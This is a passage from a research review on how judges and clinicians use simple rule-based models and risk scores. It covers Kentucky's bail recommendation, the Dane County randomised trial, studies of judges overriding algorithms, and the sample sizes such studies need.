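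This result strongly supports Rudin's warning about post-hoc explanations. Readable rules led students to trust a model that others from the same group rejected when they saw how it actually worked. The result also supports inherently interpretable models, because the model was itself a kind of decision set, and nearly everyone who read it rejected it. Six more students could ask a program for different descriptions of the model, and only one trusted it. This suggests that being able to ask questions offers some protection, though six is a very small group.

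The test did not measure whether the students could apply the rules to a particular defendant.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studied more experienced lawyers, but in banking. Nine experts in European data-protection law acted as a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of why a model had refused a customer credit. Every expert saw an attribution explanation, and four also saw a pair of if-then rules. One rule gave the reason for the refusal, and the other gave conditions under which the model would have approved the loan.

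Overall, the lawyers found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their answers were similar whether the model had refused the customer correctly or by mistake. Only four of them read the rules, so the study cannot show whether rules worked better than charts. The lawyers judged whether an explanation complied with the law largely by whether it would help the customer exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision.

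A decision list could meet part of that standard, since a customer or defendant can dispute a fact in the line that applied, or argue that the fact should not count. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes explanations built from claims, their grounds and exceptions, on the view that legal disputes have the same structure. Decision lists also work by exceptions, but this resemblance does not guarantee that lawyers will find a list easy to follow, and the paper leaves the question of how legal professionals use such explanations to future research.

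### When judges follow a score and when they set it aside

In two studies, researchers interviewed judges about the scores they use at work. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early, one each on the East Coast, in the Midwest and on the West Coast. The article does not give the number of judges. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. They worked in four large urban courts in different regions of the United States, which used different tools, and made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

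Judges relied on scores most when they were short of time or information. The hearings in Esthappan's study typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges received the file as the case began. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he wanted to know what had produced a high score and whether he agreed, but when he was in a hurry he went straight to the number. His interest in what produced the score is a good argument for showing judges a readable rule, though his habit when rushed suggests that some judges would read only the prediction on a busy day.

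Very high and very low scores were also more persuasive. Judge Williams, in Esthappan's study, found them the most useful. One of Yacoby and colleagues' eight judges said much the same, and went back to the individual facts when a score was between 3 and 5. Judges like these would probably find a list's reasons most useful when the score is in the middle of the scale.

Judges may follow a recommendation that did not change their decision. In DeMichele and colleagues' study, the judges who liked the PSA most tended to say that it confirmed what they had already decided, and they thought it would be more useful to younger colleagues. In an earlier national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may comply for other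 reasons. One of the eight judges in the think-aloud study believed the court had asked judges to follow the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered a weaker message, that judges kept their discretion but that nobody could evaluate a tool they never followed.

Judges set a score aside when they thought it missed something important. In both the think-aloud study and DeMichele and colleagues' interviews, they gave the example of domestic violence cases, where they wanted to know about the victim's fears and any earlier abuse. Others mentioned weapons or mental illness. Judge Garcia, in Esthappan's study, described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long record produced a high score. She rejected the strict conditions that were recommended. Esthappan later watched her detain a man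 despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple way to think about such decisions:

model's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, which both the judge and the model can use. U is useful information that only the judge has, such as a sign of remorse. ε (epsilon) is noise, such as tiredness or a misleading impression of the defendant's manner. A judge who overrides a model because of U may improve on it, while one who responds to ε will probably do worse. Judges' accounts cannot show which of the two they responded to, because a misleading impression can feel like insight. Esthappan found that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate. Such views may be relevant to how much danger a court should accept, but they are not evidence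 that a defendant will miss a hearing.

Judges had trouble with the facts a tool left out as well as those it used. DeMichele and colleagues report that some judges who had worked with an earlier tool found it disorienting and counterintuitive when familiar facts were removed. If a judge has spent years treating stable housing as a sign of reliability, a list without it may look incomplete even if housing adds nothing to the prediction.

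Judges who knew which facts a tool used still disagreed about whether it was fair. Several saw the PSA as neutral because it leaves out race. Another pointed out that police stop and arrest men of colour more often, so a prior conviction partly reflects police practice.

The judges in DeMichele and colleagues' study also wanted to know how the developers had built the PSA and how accurate it was on local cases. One judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together about 80%, but the study did not measure any of this. A decision list would show judges which facts count and how they combine, but a court would still have to tell them how often the list is wrong. Wording may also matter, since one judge preferred to see the percentage of similar people who came back to court rather than the percentage who did not, whereas the lists described earlier usually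 give the risk of the bad outcome.

### Using a score to justify a decision

A judge may also use a score to defend a decision in public. Several of the judges Esthappan interviewed feared news coverage if a defendant they released hurt someone, and judges in one court spoke of not wanting a decision to put them in the next day's newspaper. Judges faced no similar scrutiny for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. In two of the four courts, judges also had to stand for re-election.

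A score lets a judge share responsibility for a decision. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score when a victim wanted a defendant locked up but he intended to set a bond. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often opened by saying that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When a score did not suit them, they said "despite" the score and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

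Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively and that this helps them legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. Judge Hall used the score to defend a lenient decision, and Judge Garcia overrode one high score and one low one. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how these habits affect who goes to jail.

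If judges treated a decision list in the same way, they would have more specific reasons to cite. "He is 22 and has two prior offences" sounds more like a legal reason than "he scored 5", and could make a selective decision look better justified than it is. A specific reason would also give the defence something to answer. A lawyer could show that one of the offences belongs to someone else, or that the judge released another defendant last week who matched the same line of the list. With only a total score, the lawyer would first have to find out where the points came from.

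## Court data: whether judges follow simple scores and recommendations

Researchers cannot tell how often a score changes judges' decisions from what judges say about scores. They need to compare decisions judges made with the advice to comparable decisions made without it. Kentucky's 2011 change to its bail law allowed such a comparison, as did a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a large mid-Atlantic city, economists examined whether judges who overrode the advice did better than the tool.

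Each of these places used a points score joined to a short if-then recommendation, not a decision list. The studies are still useful because they show how working judges treat a model that has few inputs, uses simple arithmetic, and is at least partly visible to them.

### From facts to points to a recommendation

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, prints the questions that Kentucky's pretrial officers used from March 2011 to mid-2013. Each answer that counts against the defendant adds points:

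| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
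| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 to 24 is high. From June 2011, state law added a recommendation:

1. If the risk is low or moderate, then recommend release without money bail.
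2. Else make no recommendation.

Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting while he has another case pending, which adds 7 points to his risk score. He moved to the area four months ago (2 points), once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case (2) and has a misdemeanour conviction (2). He has a steady job, and no other item on the list adds points. His total of 13 is moderate risk, so the law recommends release without money bail. If he had also missed a court date for a criminal traffic violation, his score would be 14, which is high risk, and the law would make no recommendation.

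Kentucky's officers told judges a defendant's risk level over the phone but not the number of points, so a judge would not know how close the defendant was to the cutoff for another level.

The PSA, which Dane County used, is more open. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires every report to show the defendant's result on each of the nine facts, along with the three scores. But the six-point scales lose some detail, since the raw points for a new arrest run from 0 to 13, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The PSA rules also forbid court staff to work out the scores by hand because of the risk of human error, even though the sums are easy.

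### Kentucky: a new recommendation, but the same predictions

In most places, a score and a recommendation arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels when the recommendation began on 8 June 2011, and the points system stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to study the recommendation's effect on about 131,000 first bail decisions. The law that introduced the recommendation also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

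Before the change, about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only about a third of them without money bail. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and its recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

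Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about half. It did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. A general shift towards leniency would probably have affected both groups.

Albright also compared defendants just below the line with those just above it. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 have nearly the same predicted risk, but only those with 13 get the recommendation. After the change, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap has other causes, since defendants with 13 points are labelled "moderate" and those with 14 "high", and those with 14 are more likely to have a felony conviction. These differences also existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points.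 Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

A remaining problem was that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Gap in release without money bail | Before June 2011 | After |
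|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

If judges respond to the label the same way whenever they hear it, the second row suggests that they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail, that effect is an increase of 30% to 40% for people near the line.

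That effect is large in relative terms, but it changes the decision for only about one borderline defendant in 20. Even after the 15-point rise, judges still required money bail or detained the defendant in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise.

### Why a recommendation might work without new information

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a released defendant missed court or committed a crime. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when:

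chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of misconduct > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detention

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being arrested again if released, and would receive 10 units of criticism if either happened. The expected penalty for release is 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 3 units of criticism, so its expected penalty is 1.5 units and the judge requires bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong, and the criticism might fall to 6 units. The expected penalty for release is then 1.2 units, so the judge chooses release, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

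The best evidence for this comes from Albright's analysis of obviously low-risk defendants, who were charged with misdemeanours and had no points. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these defendants are good prospects for release, yet judges had been requiring money or detention in about a third of their cases. After the recommendation began, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

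So the recommendation itself influenced judges, apart from the prediction it conveyed. It is less certain that it did so by reducing blame, because Albright had no measure of the criticism judges expected. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason for disagreeing. Any of these three explanations would produce the same rise in the court records.

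### Dane County: a randomised trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report the initial results of what they believe was the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in a criminal court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated PSA scores for arrested people due to appear at a first hearing. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

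The main choice was between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave after signing a promise to return, and a cash bond, which requires a deposit. As Imai and colleagues describe it, the recommendation can be written as:

1. If the violence flag is on, or either score is 6, then recommend a large cash bond.
2. Else if either score is 5, then recommend a small cash bond.
3. Else recommend a signature bond.

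This last step has the form of a decision list, but its conditions are scores, not facts about the defendant.

The first analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first year. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| | With printout (948 cases) | Without printout (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Small cash bond | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Large cash bond | 11.9% | 11.2% |
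| Missed court | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The printout barely changed the overall mix of decisions or what defendants did afterwards. Imai and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

Averages like these can hide changes in opposite directions. If the printout caused some high-scoring defendants to get cash bonds instead of signature bonds, and an equal number of low-scoring defendants to get signature bonds instead of cash bonds, the totals would stay the same. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore counted how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation. It matched in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it.

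The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The comparison also shows that a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that judges follow a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but this judge agreed with it about that often without seeing it.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results from the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They too found a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bonds of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But the printout had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness.

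Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons, though they say neither is certain. First, the scores did not separate defendants well. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to matter little. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bond, so even a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct by changing the type of bond.

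*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge also read a police account of the incident and heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, usually within three to seven minutes. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the judge ordinarily granted it, so the printout could do little to change the result in those cases. Still, in the first year's data, the type and amount of bail clearly varied less from case to case when the printout was available.

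### Would the judge have behaved differently in another trial?

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of the Dane County trial may have affected how the judge responded. The usual analysis assumes that a printout in one case has no influence on the next. But the data they discuss come from only one judge, who saw the scores in some cases and not in others. The judge might have ignored the scores altogether in order to treat every case alike, or might have learned from the printouts which facts matter and applied that lesson to cases without one. Either response would make the scores look less influential than they would be if the judge saw them in every case.

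They describe three ways in which a judge's willingness to follow advice could change during a trial:

- **Exposure:** the judge follows the advice more as it appears in a larger share of cases.
- **Capacity:** the judge follows it less as more defendants are rated high-risk, because the court can respond to only so many warnings.
- **Trust:** the judge follows it less after seeing it make mistakes.

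In the simplest version of the exposure model, a judge follows the advice only if the share of earlier cases with advice is above a threshold. If that threshold were 60%, an experiment that provided advice in half of all cases would find no effect, but judges would always follow the advice if a court provided it in every case.

Raji and Liu support their argument with research in psychology and with simulations that use the Dane County data. They did not observe judges in trials with different designs, so their argument remains a hypothesis about this judge. It could help explain why a recommendation seemed to matter more in Kentucky, where it applied to every low- and moderate-risk defendant. But Kentucky's recommendation also had the authority of a statute, and it always favoured release. In Dane County, when the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher.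 The difference between the two places is therefore weak evidence for the exposure model.

### Do judges improve on the advice when they override it?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Like the PSA, the city's tool turned points into six-point scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges saw the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation, and had been trained in how the scoring worked.

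Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The recommendations still had some influence, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge might override the tool because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she thinks the court should release more people or fewer. To separate these, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

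effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The tool would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to two extra cases. If she had agreed with the tool's ranking and disagreed only about how many people to release, the two figures would have been the same.

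As with the simulated bail rules, the outcomes of people the judge jailed are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated them by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random within each shift. Among defendants with scores below a given line, some judges release 80% and others 95%. The researchers worked out how misconduct changes as the release rate rises, then extended the trend to 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. The result depends on that extension being accurate, but it was similar when they drew the trend in other ways.

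On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, while the remaining 10%, or about six of the 62, did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. These shares are estimates, because the figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to place each judge reliably in a group.

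The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and not enough to warning signs noted by pretrial officers. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic facts such as race.

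This looks like the opposite of the result in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations automatically would have produced more mistakes than the judge made. Much of the difference may come from what each study tested. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations themselves, including how strict they were. A tool can rank defendants reasonably well and still give bad recommendations if its cutoff is in the wrong place. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 37% of the cases without a printout, and the judge required it in 25%.

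### Misunderstanding, disagreement and other aims

A judge may depart from a recommendation because they don't understand it, disagree with it, or have other aims and incentives. A more readable model might help with misunderstanding, but it would do little for a judge who understands the advice and worries about press criticism.

Court records show what judges decided but not what they thought the scores meant, so they contain very little about understanding. Kentucky's recommendation was too simple for many judges to have misread, though they may have had a poor idea of how much risk "moderate" meant. In the clearest example, from Greiner and colleagues' interviews in Dane County, a judge who reviewed bail after the first hearing used the two six-point scores and the records behind them but paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how it was calculated. Advancing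 Pretrial's *How the PSA Works* lists the five facts that go into the flag, including a current violent charge and an earlier violent conviction. A rule that stated these facts beside the flag would have shown him what went into it. Nobody has measured how many departures from scores or recommendations have such a simple cause.

Angelova and colleagues' method separates judges who want a different number of releases from those who rank defendants differently, and most of the judges they studied must have ranked them differently. But the method can't show why, because a judge who misread a score could make the same overrides, with the same poor results, as one who read it correctly and trusted a hunch instead.

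A judge with another aim could also appear to be bad at predicting misconduct. For example, if she jails people to punish them, some of them will be low-risk. Angelova and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the city's law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Both points make other aims less likely, but neither establishes a judge's motives in a particular case.

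The Kentucky study provides the best evidence that something besides prediction affects judges' decisions. Judges changed their decisions even about people with no points, whom they already had good reason to consider low-risk, so a misunderstood score or a new belief about risk probably doesn't explain the change. Random assignment in the Dane County trial shows how much the printout changed decisions, but not why the judge still departed from it in a quarter of the cases where it was available.

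At sentencing, it is even harder to rule out that judges have other aims, because the law lets them consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of Virginia, where judges receive a recommendation on whether to divert a convicted person from prison. Judges' departures from the recommendation were related to the person's age, marital status, employment and race, with longer sentences for black defendants. The recommendations also had less effect over time. A judge who sends a low-risk person to prison may understand and believe the score but still think the crime deserves prison.

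## What these study designs can and cannot show

The table lists the main studies of how people use rules and scores and shows which of the five meanings of "follow" each one measured. "Willing to use" covers both what people said and how often they acted on the model's recommendations.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Apply to a case | Describe a class | Spot a mistake | Willing to use | Decide better |
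|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 47 students | Decision list or decision set | | Yes | | | |
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 graduate students | List and tree approximating a complex model | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 online workers | Decision sets about aliens | Yes | | | | |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | 41 law students | A bail model's own rules, or rules describing it | | | | Yes | |
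| Pazzani and colleagues | 2 neurologists | Decision lists | | | | Yes | |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Rules approximating a complex model | | | | Yes | |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Tree approximating a complex model | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Jung, Zerlik and colleagues | 4 physicians | Mock-up of a rule approximating a planned program | | | | Yes | |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Prescribing rules beside a recommendation | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
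| Stiell and colleagues | Doctors at 12 hospitals | Clinical decision rules | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges | Points score with hypothetical changes | | | | Yes | |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | 1 judge | Points score and recommendation | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Angelova and colleagues | 62 judges | Points score and recommendation | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies measured whether anyone could spot a mistake in a learned decision list or make better decisions with one. Only the Canadian hospital trials tested whether professionals could apply a rule correctly. Nobody asked a doctor or judge to describe a whole class of cases, and none of the judges saw a decision list. In a newer comparison, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants have to predict a model's output and change one fact so that the output changes. The topics include wine quality and mushrooms,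 so this study does not fill these gaps either.

### Eight judges and four physicians

Once the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study understood the hypothetical changes, they ignored them. Treat that as zero judges out of eight. If a share *p* of all judges would use such explanations, the chance that eight judges picked at random would all ignore them is (1 − *p*)⁸. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 31%:

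(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

Even if no judge in the sample used the explanations, up to 31% of all judges might use them. Researchers would need a sample of 59 judges, none of whom used them, to bring that upper limit below 5%.

The judges completed 4.4 cases each on average, or about 35 in all. Counting these as 35 separate results, which would lower the limit to about 8%, would be a mistake because a judge who thinks hypotheticals are improper will probably ignore them in every case. The Dane County trial has the same problem on a larger scale. Its first analysis covered 1,891 cases but only one judge, so it provides plenty of evidence about that judge but very little about judges in general.

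Small samples are better at showing that a problem is common. All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. If fewer than 69% of judges would make this mistake, the chance of all eight making it would be below 5%.

These limits assume a random sample, but Yacoby and colleagues approached some judges directly and found others through "snowball sampling", in which participants suggest further participants. Judges who recommend one another may think alike, and the formula can't correct for that.

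The four German physicians who rejected the rule for ventilator settings are harder still to generalise from. If a share *p* of all such physicians would object, the chance that four out of four do is *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 47%. With 5% as the cutoff, the true share could be as low as 47%. But Jung, Zerlik and colleagues had invited five members of a single research group involved in the project, and the four who came discussed the rule together before rating it individually. If one of them persuaded the other three, the study collected only one independent opinion, and the lower limit drops to 5%. The physicians' reasons are still useful, because an objection can be right even if few people share it.

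### One list and one set

The Stanford experiment has enough students to show a clear difference between the two models. Each group's share of correct descriptions has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the 64-point gap between the set and the list has a standard error of about 8.5 points. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance in which students saw which model.

However, the students saw only one list and one set. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that when a single example represents each category, the sample size is effectively one, however many people take part. In their example, several teams had filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible each was. Some teams found children less credible, some found them more credible, and others found no difference.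 Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) then filmed 42 witnesses: 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied much more within each age group than between groups, and a randomly picked eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly picked adult. The earlier results may therefore have depended on which child and adult each team filmed.

Decision lists may vary just as much. One list might mention each diagnosis once, while another scatters it over three lines. Nobody has measured how much this matters, but an assumed figure shows the consequence. Suppose that the share of correct descriptions has a standard deviation of 20 points from one list to another, and the same from one set to another. The uncertainty about the average difference between the two formats is then:

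√(20² + 20² + 8.5²) ≈ 29.5 points

The average advantage of sets could then be about 6 points or more. With a hundred times as many students, the 8.5 would shrink to 0.85, but the total uncertainty would still be 28 points. With the original number of students spread over ten lists and ten sets, it would fall to about 12. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* proves that, in studies where the same people respond to the same materials, adding participants typically raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which can be low if there are few materials.

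In the Canadian trials, much the same campaign reduced imaging with the neck rule but not with the head rule. If the researchers had tested only the neck rule, they could easily have concluded that a short rule and an hour's class generally reduce imaging.

Researchers may not need dozens of models to deal with this. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen examples can be more than enough, provided researchers look at the result for each one. In a study he reanalyses, people on average found it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. But nearly half of the study's 20 pairs of stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and Simonsohn wonders whether people wanted to reveal that secret to get him help.

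Researchers comparing lists and sets could choose their examples similarly. They could take ten decision lists and rewrite each as a decision set that makes the same prediction for every patient, writing out the exclusions that "else" implies. The two versions would then contain the same medical facts and be equally accurate. If sets were easier to describe in eight of the ten pairs, the other two might show which kinds of lists are no harder to describe than sets.

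### Ratings and artificial tasks

Most evidence from clinicians consists of ratings, and most evidence from students consists of answers to questions about what a model will predict. Both are easier to collect than decisions, but their value depends on whether they predict how well people decide with the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether they do.

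In two experiments, online volunteers looked at photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated program gave its answer along with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The paper describes the ingredient lists as general rules, although they were not written as if-then statements. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the program's answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the program's help.

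| | Predicting the program's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the examples | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Correct with examples, when the program was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Correct with ingredient lists, when the program was wrong | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when the task changed. People making decisions rejected wrong advice more often when they saw examples, though they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. This difference in rejecting wrong advice was the most important one, and the prediction task did not reveal it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

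Predicting a program's answer may force people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can just glance at it. This would also apply to decision lists. A student who has to work out what a list predicts must read it, but a doctor who is shown the prediction doesn't have to.

Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through the decision task in person, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Most were graduate students, so the difference may be due to who took part. But if talking does make people pay more attention to explanations, the eight judges probably studied theirs more closely than they would in court, which makes it more notable that they ignored them.

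More recent studies also find that people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated program would classify graphs, using highlighted regions that were supposed to show what the program had used. Averaged across versions of the task, people's ratings of the explanations correlated at most 0.24 with the accuracy of their predictions. In the version with the least accurate highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the program worked, although the group was right only 52.5% of the time and guessing would give 50%.

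The experiment also tested separately whether people could apply a model and whether they could describe it. Among the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 answers correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the program used, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of those 11 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words, but a test of one skill can't replace a test of the other.

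Doctors' ratings have similar weaknesses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors choose drug doses for 16 patients each. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not relate to how closely they followed the accompanying advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* studied 19 intensive care physicians and found that their usefulness ratings were also unrelated to how long they looked at the explanations. These results are weaker evidence than Buçinca and colleagues', because a doctor may find an explanation useful when it persuades her to reject the advice. The dosing study could not test for this because it had no agreed right answers.

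There is evidence on the other side. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones whose estimates improved when explanations were added, with a correlation of 0.74. With only ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. These clinicians also used the explanations for 65 images, and people may judge an explanation more accurately after that much use than after seeing it a few times.

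Explanations can also help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of medical images and reports that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies. But these totals don't show that trust rose in the same studies in which diagnosis improved. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. A decision list that people rate highly is therefore worth testing, but doctors may not use one with low ratings.

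### How large a trial would need to be

Suppose doctors make the right decision in 70% of cases without a decision list, and researchers want to find out whether a list raises this to 80%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

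The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors are better than others. If each doctor decides *m* cases, and decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of ρ (rho), researchers must multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten cases each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the trial needs about 550 decisions per group, from about 55 doctors.

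| Cases per clinician | Correlation | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 42 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 107 |

Adding cases per clinician helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs at least 29 clinicians per group, even if each decides thousands of cases.

The real gain may also be smaller than ten percentage points. One study in the imaging review found that explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A trial with the same design would need about 5,700 independent decisions per group, or nearly 1,100 clinicians with ten cases each, to detect a gain that small.

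Measuring over-reliance takes more clinicians than these figures suggest, because only the cases with wrong predictions count. If two of each clinician's ten cases had wrong predictions, and a list raised correct decisions in those cases from 48% to 63% (the size of the gap in the experiment with meals), the trial would need about 93 clinicians per group. That is despite the effect being larger than a rise from 70% to 80%. Jacobs and colleagues tested 220 clinicians, but with one bad recommendation per kind of explanation, even that was too few to show whether rules for prescribing protect people from bad advice.

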